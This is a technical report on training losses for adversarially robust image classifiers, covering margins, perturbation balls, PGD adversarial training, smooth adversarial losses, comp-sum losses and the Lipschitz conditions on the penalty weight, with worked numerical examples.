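# Training losses that penalise the worst-case change in class scores under small input perturbations

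## Class scores, perturbation balls and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to cause a mistake. Neural networks that classify photographs with high accuracy usually lack it. Changing the pixels too faintly for a person to notice can often make them misclassify an image they had classified correctly. This is a concern in uses such as driving and medical diagnosis. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign because of a small label on it.

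The usual remedy is to change how the network is trained. One way is to train it on altered images instead of the originals. Another is to keep the originals and add a penalty to the training loss (the number that training is meant to reduce). This penalty measures how much a small alteration can change the network's output. Smooth adversarial losses, the subject of this report, are penalties of this kind.

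### Class scores and the zero-one loss

A classifier with $n$ classes turns an input $x$ into $n$ numbers, $h(x,1), \dots, h(x,n)$. These are its class scores, or logits, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. Suppose a network tells cats, dogs and frogs apart, and a picture of a cat gets 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and −1.0 for frog. The prediction is "cat", which is right. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave it unchanged, so the information lies in the differences between the score of the true class $y$ and the other scores. Here they are 1.5 (cat over dog) and 5.0 (cat over frog). Together these $n-1$ differences form the score-difference vector, (1.5, 5.0), and the smallest of them is the margin:

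$$\rho_h(x,y) = h(x,y) - \max_{y' \neq y} h(x,y').$$

The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. If the margin is zero, two classes tie and a fixed rule has to pick between them.

The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average over a test set is the error rate. People care about the error rate, but nobody trains a neural network directly on the zero-one loss. Training uses gradient descent, which moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the zero-one loss gives no such direction because it is flat except where it jumps between 0 and 1. After a small change to the weights, the cat picture with its margin of 1.5 still has a loss of 0, and a picture with a margin of −1.5 still has a loss of 1. Minimising the zero-one loss is also computationally hard in general, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023)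 note in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*.

Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a stand-in that changes gradually with the scores. The most common one is cross-entropy. It converts the scores into probabilities (the softmax function) and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class:

$$\ell(h,x,y) = -\log \frac{e^{h(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{h(x,y')}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{y' \neq y} e^{-(h(x,y) - h(x,y'))}\Big).$$

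The right-hand form depends only on score differences. For the cat picture, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-1.5} + e^{-5}) \approx 0.21$. If the dog score rose from 2.5 to 4.5, the margin would drop to −0.5 and the loss would rise to about 0.98, and the slope would stay large enough to train on throughout.

The standard reason why lowering the surrogate should lower the error rate is that the surrogate is a differentiable upper bound on the zero-one loss (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*). With cross-entropy, if the prediction is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\log 2$, which is about 0.69 with the natural logarithm and exactly 1 with base 2. Cross-entropy in base 2 is therefore never below the zero-one loss. This bound does not establish how close the model with the lowest surrogate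 loss comes to the lowest error its architecture can reach. Zhong (2025) treats that question at length in a doctoral dissertation, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, and the adversarial case turns out to be harder than the ordinary one.

### The perturbation ball

To say what a "slight" alteration is, one needs a distance and a limit. The perturbation ball around $x$ is the set of all inputs within distance $\gamma$ of it:

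$$B(x,\gamma) = \{x' : \|x' - x\| \le \gamma\}.$$

Two measures of the size of a change matter here. The Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$) is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$) is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. For example, a change of (0.03, −0.04) has Euclidean norm 0.05 and maximum norm 0.04.

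Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. The usual setting is the maximum norm with $\gamma = 8/255$, about 0.031, which lets all the colour values in an image rise or fall by up to 8 of the 255 steps at once. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this size on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls it "the standard perturbation budget", and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses it as the default.

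A change of eight steps in each colour value is nearly invisible, but its effects on the class scores can add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose the gap between the cat and dog scores were a weighted sum of those numbers, with every weight of size 0.02. An attacker who moves each value by 8/255 in whichever direction shrinks the gap would reduce it by $3072 \times 0.02 \times 8/255 \approx 1.93$, enough to erase a margin of 1.5. This change has Euclidean length $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, whereas the common Euclidean limit on the same dataset is 0.5.

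The perturbation ball is mathematically convenient but models only a narrow range of what can go wrong. A sticker on a traffic sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the altered image lies outside a maximum-norm ball of radius 8/255. Robustness inside the ball therefore does not guarantee robustness to the sticker.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

The ball gives the zero-one loss a stricter counterpart. The adversarial zero-one loss is 1 if the classifier gets any input in the ball wrong, and 0 if it gets all of them right:

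$$\ell_\gamma(h,x,y) = \sup_{x' \in B(x,\gamma)} \ell_{0-1}(h,x',y).$$

"Sup", short for supremum, can be read as "the largest value". A classifier is robust at $x$ when the margin stays positive over the whole ball.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which it labels every point in the perturbation ball correctly. Each ball contains the original input, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is also much harder to measure. Clean accuracy takes one evaluation per image, but nobody can try every point in a ball of 3,072 dimensions. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches the ball for a misclassified point, and count the images on which it fails. A failed search does not prove that no such point exists, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true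 figure, and a stronger attack may lower it.

### Adversarial training

Optimising the adversarial zero-one loss directly is NP-hard for most families of models, according to Mao and colleagues, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected. So a surrogate comes in again. The obvious choice is to take an ordinary surrogate such as cross-entropy and use its largest value over the ball, a supremum-based loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote the resulting problem as a minimum over a maximum. With $\theta$ for the weights of the network, $L$ for the surrogate and $\delta$ for the change to the input,

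$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \gamma} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. Adversarial training alternates between the two parts. For each image in a batch, it searches the ball for the input with the highest loss. Then it updates the weights by gradient descent on those inputs, with their true labels, as if they were the training data.

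The search normally uses projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, the direction in pixel space in which the loss rises fastest. It then takes a step of size $\alpha$ that way (under the maximum norm, it moves every colour value by $\alpha$ up or down, following the sign of the gradient) and, if the step has left the ball, projects the point back to the nearest one inside. It repeats this a fixed number of times:

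$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\gamma)}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) remains the most widely used search for this purpose, according to *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024). The search maximises the loss, but it is called descent because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.

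Neither the search for the worst input nor the weight update is guaranteed to work for real networks. The loss has many local maxima within the ball, and PGD may stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The weight update treats the altered input as fixed, although the worst input depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and the search has found a true maximum. Neither condition held in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, but the loss on altered inputs still fell steadily during training.

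On CIFAR-10 their network reached a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. Because results vary with the attack, comparing networks requires a standard test, which is now usually AutoAttack. It combines four attacks: two self-tuning versions of PGD with different losses, a search for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and a random search that needs no gradients.

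Robustness has improved considerably since then, but robust training lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the 98 robust models that the leaderboard RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifier in the comparison reaches 99.5% on clean images. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. For 41 of the 98 models, Bunzel found a published clean accuracy for the same architecture with ordinary training, and the robust versions were on average 7.92 points less accurate on clean images. A new training loss thus has both clean and robust accuracy to improve, and it is easy to raise one by lowering the other.

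Robey and colleagues object to the supremum-based loss. They argue that training should minimise an upper bound on the classification error, but that the search for the worst perturbation should not maximise one, because the input with the highest surrogate loss may still be classified correctly. For example, a three-class classifier might give the true class probability 0.34 and the others 0.33 each at one point in the ball. Its prediction there is correct, and the cross-entropy is 1.08. At another point in the same ball, it might give the true class 0.45, a rival 0.50 and the third class 0.05. That prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. A perfect search for the highest loss would therefore choose the first point over the second and miss the error.

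The objection is sound, but for cross-entropy it applies only to a limited range of losses. With ten classes, a correct prediction gives the true class a probability of at least 0.1, so its loss is at most $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, and any point with a higher loss is misclassified. Losses between 0.69 and 2.30 are ambiguous. That is still a wide range for a robust network on CIFAR-10, which classifies many images correctly by small margins.

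### A penalty on the change in score differences

Adversarial training minimises a single term, the loss at the worst point in the perturbation ball. This loss can be high because the classifier does badly on the original image, or because its scores change a lot when the image changes slightly. The alternative is to penalise these two problems in separate terms. Lipschitz continuity connects this objective to adversarial training. A function $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input, so $|f(a) - f(b)| \le K|a - b|$ for all $a$ and $b$. For example, if $f$ is 2-Lipschitz, inputs 0.3 apart have outputs at most 0.6 apart. When a loss is Lipschitz in the score differences, limiting how far those differences can move also limits how far the loss can rise above its clean value.

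This suggests training on the ordinary loss at the unaltered input, plus a constant $\nu$ times the largest change in the score differences that any input in the ball can cause. Awasthi and colleagues (Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong) published this objective in 2023 under the name of smooth adversarial loss, and Mao and colleagues, the same group without Awasthi, extended it that year to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. TRADES, a well-known method from 2019, also adds a penalty to a clean loss, but its penalty compares predicted probabilities. With $\Delta_h(x,y)$ for the score-difference vector, the smooth adversarial loss is

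$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(h,x,y) = \ell(h,x,y) + \nu \sup_{x' \in B(x,\gamma)} \big\| \Delta_h(x',y) - \Delta_h(x,y) \big\|_2 .$$

The formula defines the ball using a distance between pictures' pixels, usually the maximum norm, and computes the penalty using the Euclidean distance between score differences. For the cat picture, suppose that the alteration with the largest effect moves the score differences from (1.5, 5.0) to (0.9, 4.4). Both change by 0.6, so the penalty is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.85$. With $\nu = 1$ and cross-entropy as the clean loss, the total is $0.21 + 0.85 = 1.06$, even though the model still classifies the altered picture as a cat.

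## From a worst-case loss to a clean loss plus a penalty

The smooth adversarial loss is an upper bound on a supremum-based loss, which is the highest loss in the perturbation ball. Awasthi and colleagues split this highest loss into the loss at the unaltered input and the increase that the worst alteration causes. They then replaced the increase with a penalty that is at least as large when $\nu$ is large enough. The required $\nu$ depends on the number of classes, and the paper's main text and appendix give different conditions for it.

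### Two classes

A binary classifier needs only one score, $h(x)$. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, the sign of $h(x)$ is the prediction, and the product $y\,h(x)$ is the margin. The loss is a function $\Phi$ of this margin. The derivation requires $\Phi$ to be $\mu$-Lipschitz and non-increasing, where non-increasing means that a higher margin never gives a higher loss.

Since $\Phi$ is non-increasing, the highest loss in the ball is the loss at the lowest margin. Let $m = y\,h(x)$ be the clean margin and $m_* = \inf_{x' \in B(x,\gamma)} y\,h(x')$ the lowest one ("inf", short for infimum, is the smallest value). Adding and subtracting the clean loss gives

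$$\sup_{x' \in B(x,\gamma)} \Phi(y\,h(x')) = \Phi(m_*) = \Phi(m) + \big[\Phi(m_*) - \Phi(m)\big].$$

So far nothing has changed. The Lipschitz property then limits the bracket to $\mu$ times the drop in the margin, so for any $\nu \ge \mu$

$$\Phi(m_*) \le \Phi(m) + \nu\,(m - m_*).$$

The right-hand side is the smooth adversarial loss for two classes.

The $\rho$-margin loss makes this concrete. It is 1 for margins of 0 or less, 0 for margins of $\rho$ or more, and a straight line in between:

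$$\Phi_\rho(t) = \min\{\max\{0,\, 1 - t/\rho\},\, 1\}.$$

Here $\rho$ is a fixed threshold, whereas $\rho_h(x,y)$ is a classifier's margin at an input. The line drops by 1 over a distance of $\rho$, so $\mu = 1/\rho$. If $\rho = \nu = 1$ and an input's margin can fall from 0.8 to 0.3, the clean loss is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.5. Their sum, the smooth adversarial loss, is 0.7, which equals the worst-case loss. If the margin can instead fall from 2.0 to 1.5, the worst-case loss is 0 but the smooth adversarial loss is 0.5. The bound is loose in the second case because $\mu$ is the steepest slope of $\Phi$, and the penalty uses this slope even where $\Phi$ is flat.

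### Max, sum and constrained losses

With $n$ classes, a loss has to combine $n-1$ score differences into one number. Awasthi and colleagues repeated the derivation for three existing families of multi-class losses, each built from a function $\Phi$ with the same two properties.

One example can illustrate all of them. Suppose a classifier gives an image the scores (2.0, 0.5, 0), with the true class first, and the most damaging perturbation in the ball changes them to (1.2, 0.9, 0.1). The score-difference vector then changes from (1.5, 2.0) to (0.3, 1.1).

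Crammer and Singer's 2001 form of the max loss is $\Phi(\rho_h(x,y))$. It depends only on the margin, which is the smallest of the differences, so the two-class argument applies unchanged. The penalty is the largest drop in the margin, which is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 in the example. The condition $\nu \ge \mu$ is enough.

The sum loss (Weston and Watkins, 1998) applies $\Phi$ to every difference and adds up the results. Write $\Delta_{y'}$ for the clean difference between the true class and class $y'$, and $\Delta'_{y'}$ for the same difference after an alteration. The increase in the loss then satisfies

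$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \big[\Phi(\Delta'_{y'}) - \Phi(\Delta_{y'})\big] \;\le\; \mu \sum_{y' \neq y} |\Delta'_{y'} - \Delta_{y'}| \;\le\; \mu\sqrt{n-1}\; \|\Delta' - \Delta\|_2 .$$

The first inequality uses the Lipschitz property once for each rival class. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the absolute values of $k$ numbers add up to at most $\sqrt{k}$ times their Euclidean length. In the example, the differences fall by 1.2 and 0.9, which add up to 2.1 and have Euclidean length $\sqrt{1.44 + 0.81} = 1.5$, so the inequality is $2.1 \le \sqrt{2} \times 1.5 \approx 2.12$. The two sides are nearly equal because the two changes are similar in size.

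The constrained loss (Lee, Lin and Wahba, 2004) uses the scores of the wrong classes directly and requires all $n$ scores to sum to zero, so lowering the wrong scores forces the true one up. For this family, *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) considers the exponential $e^{-u}$, the hinge $\max\{0, 1-u\}$ and the square of the hinge as choices of $\Phi$. The derivation has the same two steps as for the sum loss, with wrong-class scores in place of differences. In the example, subtracting the mean from each set of scores meets the constraint. The perturbation then moves the two wrong scores from (−0.33, −0.83) to (0.17, −0.63), a distance of 0.54.

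| Family | Clean loss | Penalty, to be multiplied by $\nu$ | Condition on $\nu$ | Penalty in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | $\Phi(\rho_h(x,y))$ | $\rho_h(x,y) - \inf_{x'} \rho_h(x',y)$ | $\nu \ge \mu$ | 1.2 |
| Sum | $\sum_{y' \neq y} \Phi(h(x,y) - h(x,y'))$ | $\sup_{x'} \lVert \Delta_h(x',y) - \Delta_h(x,y) \rVert_2$ | $\nu \ge \sqrt{n-1}\,\mu$ | 1.5 |
| Constrained | $\sum_{y' \neq y} \Phi(-h(x,y'))$, scores summing to 0 | $\sup_{x'}$ of the Euclidean distance between the vectors of wrong-class scores | $\nu \ge \sqrt{n-1}\,\mu$ | 0.54 |

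The max penalty counts only a fall in the margin, while the other two count movement in any direction. If an alteration raised the differences in the example from (1.5, 2.0) to (2.7, 2.9), the sum penalty would again be 1.5, although the classifier would have become more confident in the right answer. Since $\Phi$ is non-increasing, only falling differences can raise the loss, so a penalty that counted only falls would still give an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

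Awasthi and colleagues built their algorithm, PSAL, on sum losses. They rejected max losses because the maximum over rival classes is not differentiable where two rivals tie for second place. According to Zhong, max losses also have no useful consistency guarantee when there are more than two classes and $\Phi$ is convex. Any bound on the excess error rate that holds for every data distribution is at least one half, even for a model that has reached the lowest possible surrogate loss. This result does not apply to the $\rho$-margin loss, but only because that loss is not convex.

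Awasthi and colleagues objected to constrained losses because softmax outputs are positive and sum to 1, so they cannot meet the constraint of summing to 0. This objection is weaker than the one to max losses, since a network could meet the constraint by subtracting the mean from its raw scores, as in the example above. They also expected constrained losses to be harder to optimise, but noted that their theoretical analysis could extend to these losses.

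### Replacing the clean term

The $\rho$-margin loss is poor for training because, like the zero-one loss, it is flat for margins below 0. Awasthi and colleagues therefore used it in the derivation but replaced it in the final formula. The derivation needs the Lipschitz property only to bound the increase in loss by the penalty. After that step, replacing $\Phi_\rho$ in the clean term with any larger function still gives an upper bound.

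They used two such functions, the $\rho$-logistic loss $\log_2(1 + e^{-t/\rho})$ and the $\rho$-exponential loss $e^{-t/\rho}$. Both are convex, equal 1 at $t = 0$, never fall below the $\rho$-margin loss, and still slope downward at negative margins.

After the replacement, the smooth adversarial loss is an upper bound on the worst-case $\rho$-margin loss, but not necessarily on the worst-case value of the function now in the clean term. Suppose there are two classes, $\rho = \nu = 1$, and the worst-case perturbation lowers the margin from 0 to −2. If the clean term uses the exponential, the smooth adversarial loss is $1 + 2 = 3$, which is above the worst-case $\rho$-margin loss of 1 but below the worst-case exponential loss of $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

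A smaller $\rho$ brings the $\rho$-margin loss closer to the zero-one loss, but it also makes the loss harder to optimise and its slope steeper, so $\nu$ has to be larger. The derivation also works with other curves in place of the straight line between 0 and $\rho$, but any curve that drops from 1 to 0 over that distance has a Lipschitz constant of at least $1/\rho$, so none allows a smaller $\nu$.

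### How large $\nu$ has to be

The appendix of Awasthi and colleagues' paper derives the condition $\nu \ge \sqrt{n-1}\,\mu$ for sum losses. The main text states a weaker condition, $\nu \ge \mu$, both in the description of PSAL and in Corollary 2, which gives the consistency guarantee for the smooth adversarial sum loss. The two conditions agree for two classes, but the appendix's lower bound on $\nu$ is 3 times as large for ten classes and almost 10 times as large for a hundred.

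A case with four classes shows that the weaker condition is not enough. Under the $\rho$-margin loss, with $\mu = 1/\rho$, the clean loss is 0 if all three clean differences equal $\rho$. If an alteration brings all three differences down to 0, each term of the sum rises to 1, so the loss rises to 3. The difference vector has moved by $\sqrt{3}\,\rho$. If $\nu = 1/\rho$, the clean loss plus the penalty is only $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, which is less than the altered loss it should bound. If $\nu = \sqrt{3}/\rho$, the penalty is exactly 3. The same construction works for any number of classes, so the factor $\sqrt{n-1}$ cannot be lowered for this loss.

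The inequality also fails with the larger clean term. With the $\rho$-exponential loss, each of the three differences adds $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ to the clean term, which brings the total to about 2.84, still below 3. Corollary 2 relies on this inequality, so its proof covers only $\nu \ge \sqrt{n-1}\,\mu$. Its conclusion may or may not hold for smaller $\nu$.

Later work by Mao and colleagues and by Zhong uses the stronger condition, $\nu \ge \sqrt{n-1}/\rho$. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the factor $\sqrt{n-1}$. It adapts the derivation to systems that pass each query to one of several models or human experts, where an attacker may try to send the query to the wrong one. The condition has had less influence in practice. The CIFAR-10 experiments with PSAL set both $\nu$ and $\rho$ to 1, although with ten classes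 and $\rho = 1$ the condition requires $\nu \ge 3$.

The factor comes entirely from measuring the change with the Euclidean norm. The step before Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the increase by $\mu$ times the sum of the absolute changes. A penalty on that sum would need only $\nu \ge \mu$, whatever the number of classes.

### The comp-sum family

Sum losses do not include cross-entropy when there are more than two classes, because cross-entropy takes the logarithm of a sum over the rival classes instead of adding up separate losses. The comp-sum losses of Mao and colleagues do include it. ("Comp" stands for composition.) Such a loss first adds up the exponentials of the negative score differences,

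$$u = \sum_{y' \neq y} e^{-(h(x,y) - h(x,y'))},$$

and then applies a concave function chosen by a parameter $\tau \ge 0$:

$$\Phi^\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(1+u)^{1-\tau} - 1}{1-\tau} & \tau \neq 1, \\[2mm] \log(1+u) & \tau = 1. \end{cases}$$

The quantity $1 + u$ is the reciprocal of $p$, the softmax probability of the true class, so every loss in the family is a function of $p$ alone. The table gives the main cases. Its last three columns show the loss for the clean image of the three-class example ($p \approx 0.736$), for the altered image ($p \approx 0.482$), and for an image the network gets badly wrong ($p = 0.01$).

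| $\tau$ | Name | Loss | Clean | Altered | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum-exponential | $1/p - 1$ | 0.358 | 1.074 | 99 |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | $-\log p$ | 0.306 | 0.729 | 4.61 |
| Between 1 and 2 (here 1.5) | Generalised cross-entropy | $(1 - p^{\tau-1})/(\tau-1)$ | 0.284 | 0.611 | 1.80 |
| 2 | Mean absolute error | $1 - p$ | 0.264 | 0.518 | 0.99 |

The members of the family differ mostly in how much bad mistakes count. The slope of $\Phi^\tau$ is $1/(1+u)^\tau$, which equals $p^\tau$. At $\tau = 0$ the slope is always 1, so a few badly misclassified images can dominate the average loss. At $\tau = 2$ no image can have a loss above 1, and the worst mistakes have almost no influence on training.

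Mao and colleagues compared five values of $\tau$ by training a 34-layer network without perturbations. Cross-entropy did best, with 92.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.93% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The sum-exponential loss reached 87.37% and 57.87%. The mean absolute error, which they found difficult to optimise, reached 90.35% on CIFAR-10 but only 8.99% on CIFAR-100.

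The smooth adversarial version starts from a comp-sum loss that has the $\rho$-margin loss in place of the exponential, $\Phi^\tau\big(\sum_{y' \neq y} \Phi_\rho(\Delta_{y'})\big)$. The slope of $\Phi^\tau$ never exceeds 1, so the outer function cannot increase the loss by more than the inner sum increases. The inner sum is a sum loss with $\mu = 1/\rho$, and the earlier argument bounds its increase by $\sqrt{n-1}/\rho$ times the distance between the difference vectors. Finally, $e^{-t/\rho}$ replaces the smaller $\Phi_\rho(t)$ in the clean term. Dividing every difference by $\rho$ is the same as dividing every score by $\rho$, so the result is

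$$\ell^{\text{comp}}_{\text{smooth}}(h,x,y) = \ell_\tau\Big(\frac{h}{\rho}, x, y\Big) + \nu \sup_{x' \in B(x,\gamma)} \big\| \Delta_h(x',y) - \Delta_h(x,y) \big\|_2, \qquad \nu \ge \frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{\rho},$$

where $\ell_\tau$ is the comp-sum loss with parameter $\tau$. Readers who look up the derivation will find a sign slip in both Mao and colleagues' paper and Zhong's dissertation. Their intermediate formula subtracts the true class's score from the rival's inside $\Phi_\rho$. Taken literally, that would give the highest loss to correct predictions. The final formula has the right sign.

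The division by $\rho$ affects only the clean term. In the three-class example with cross-entropy, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the clean term from 0.306 to 0.066 and raises the smallest permitted $\nu$ from 1.41 to 2.83. But $\rho$ and $\nu$ largely duplicate each other, because a network can usually rescale all its scores by adjusting its last layer, without changing its predictions. If $g = h/\rho$ denotes the rescaled scores, the loss is $\ell_\tau(g,x,y)$ plus $\nu\rho$ times the score-change penalty of $g$. The condition on $\nu$ becomes $\nu\rho \ge \sqrt{n-1}$. If there is no separate penalty on the size of the weights, only the product $\nu\rho$ affects which classifier has the lowest loss.

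### The three-class example in full

With $\rho = 1$, cross-entropy at the clean scores (2.0, 0.5, 0) is $\log(1 + e^{-1.5} + e^{-2}) \approx 0.306$. At the altered scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) it is $\log(1 + e^{-0.3} + e^{-1.1}) \approx 0.729$, so the alteration raises the cross-entropy by 0.423. The score-change penalty is 1.5. The smooth adversarial loss is therefore 1.806 with $\nu = 1$, and 2.43 with $\nu = \sqrt{2}$, the smallest value the derivation permits for three classes.

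Both totals are far above the worst-case cross-entropy. For this image, any $\nu$ above 0.29 would have covered the increase, but the derivation has to allow for less favourable scores than these. Most of the training loss here comes from the penalty, although the network classifies both versions of the image correctly.

### Score differences and raw scores

A simpler penalty would use the distance between the raw scores before and after the alteration. In the example, the three scores change by −0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, so this distance is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.16 + 0.01} = 0.9$.

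Adding the same number to every score can affect the distance between raw scores but never the score-change penalty. Suppose the alteration also added 1 to every score, giving (2.2, 1.9, 1.1). The differences would still be (0.3, 1.1), so the cross-entropy would not change and the score-change penalty would stay at 1.5, but the distance between raw scores would double to about 1.79. An alteration that only added 1 to every clean score would have a score-change penalty of 0 and a raw distance of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. A penalty on raw scores therefore discourages changes that have no effect on the classification loss.

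The score-change penalty also gives extra weight to the true class. With ten classes, a change of 1 in the true class's score moves all nine differences and gives a penalty of 3. The same change in one rival's score moves a single difference and gives a penalty of 1. The raw distance is 1 in both cases. An identity expresses the general relation. Let $d$ be the vector of score changes after subtracting their average, and $d_y$ its entry for the true class. Then

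$$\|\Delta' - \Delta\|_2^2 = \|d\|_2^2 + n\,d_y^2 .$$

In the example the average change is −0.1, so $d = (-0.7, 0.5, 0.2)$ and the right-hand side is $0.78 + 3 \times 0.49 = 2.25$, the square of 1.5. The penalty depends on the label. If the second class were the true one, the same change in scores would give $\sqrt{0.78 + 3 \times 0.25} \approx 1.24$ rather than 1.5.

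## Lipschitz constants, differentiability and the meaning of "smooth"

In optimisation, a smooth function is usually one whose gradient exists everywhere and is Lipschitz, so a short step cannot change the slope much. Smooth adversarial losses generally lack this property. Awasthi and colleagues used "smooth" to describe the penalty, which they derived from the Lipschitz property of $\Phi$. Mao and colleagues likewise call the penalty a "natural smooth term".

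A Lipschitz constant limits how steep a function is, whereas smoothness limits how fast its slope changes. The absolute value $|t|$ is 1-Lipschitz but has a corner at 0. The square $t^2$ has a Lipschitz gradient but no Lipschitz constant, because it gets steeper without limit.

### How the loss responds to the scores

For cross-entropy, a much smaller $\nu$ is enough than the general derivation requires. Write $p_{y'}$ for the softmax probability of class $y'$. Differentiating $\ell = \log(1 + \sum_{y' \neq y} e^{-\Delta_{y'}})$ with respect to one score difference gives

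$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Delta_{y'}} = -\frac{e^{-\Delta_{y'}}}{1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-\Delta_k}} = -p_{y'}.$$

The gradient is therefore the list of the rival classes' probabilities with a minus sign. Its Euclidean length is at most the sum of those probabilities, $1 - p_y$, which is below 1. So cross-entropy is 1-Lipschitz in the score-difference vector, and

$$\sup_{x' \in B(x,\gamma)} \ell(h,x',y) \;\le\; \ell(h,x,y) + \sup_{x' \in B(x,\gamma)} \|\Delta_h(x',y) - \Delta_h(x,y)\|_2 .$$

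With $\nu = 1$, clean cross-entropy plus the penalty is an upper bound on the worst-case cross-entropy for any number of classes. The general derivation needs the factor $\sqrt{n-1}$ because it allows the terms for all rival classes to have their steepest slopes at once. In cross-entropy, these slopes are probabilities that sum to at most 1, so the factor is unnecessary.

In the three-class example, a score change of 1.5 raises cross-entropy by only 0.423. The bound is loose here because it assumes a slope of 1, while the length of the gradient is 0.19 at the clean scores and 0.39 at the altered ones. The bound is nearly exact when the network is confident in one wrong class. For example, if there is a single rival class and the true class's score minus the rival's falls from −5 to −6, cross-entropy rises by 0.996. So no constant below 1 would work for all scores.

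If the clean term divides the scores by $\rho$, its Lipschitz constant is $1/\rho$, and $\nu \ge 1/\rho$ is enough. This also relaxes the condition in Mao and colleagues' consistency result for $\tau = 1$, which requires the smooth adversarial loss to be at least as large as the worst-case loss built from $\Phi_\rho$. They bounded the increase in the worst-case loss before replacing $\Phi_\rho$ with the exponential. Making the replacement first turns the loss into cross-entropy and avoids the factor $\sqrt{n-1}$.

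The bound also covers the robust error, the share of images with a misclassified point in the ball. Cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$ at any misclassified point, so the average of clean cross-entropy plus penalty, divided by $\log 2$, is at least the robust error. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when that average is below 0.69. In the three-class example the total is 1.806, which gives an uninformative bound of 2.61. The calculation needs the true supremum, because an attack that finds a smaller change in the scores gives a figure that may be too low to bound the robust error.

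Cross-entropy would allow an even smaller penalty. The absolute values of its slopes with respect to the score differences add up to less than 1, so it can rise by no more than the largest change in any single score difference. In the example, this gives a penalty of 1.2 instead of 1.5. With ten classes and nine equal changes, the Euclidean penalty is three times as large as it needs to be.

Awasthi and colleagues squared the norm in their experiments, which weakens the bound. A score change of 0.5 adds only 0.25 to the loss when squared, but it can raise cross-entropy by almost 0.5. Since $z \le z^2 + \tfrac14$ for every $z$, the squared version with $\nu = 1$ is at most 0.25 below the worst-case cross-entropy.

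Other comp-sum losses behave differently. The gradient of the loss with parameter $\tau$ has length at most $p_y^{\tau-1}(1 - p_y)$, with equality when one other class has all the remaining probability.

| $\tau$ | Steepest slope at any scores | Steepest slope when $p_y = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum-exponential) | No limit | 99 |
| 0.4 | No limit | 15.7 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
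| 2 (mean absolute error) | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The sum-exponential loss has no global Lipschitz constant. With two classes, lowering the score difference from −2 to −3 raises the loss from 7.4 to 20.1, and lowering it from −10 to −11 raises the loss by nearly 38,000. For any $\nu$, there are scores at which the loss rises by more than $\nu$ times the change in scores. The same is true of the loss for every $\tau$ below 1.

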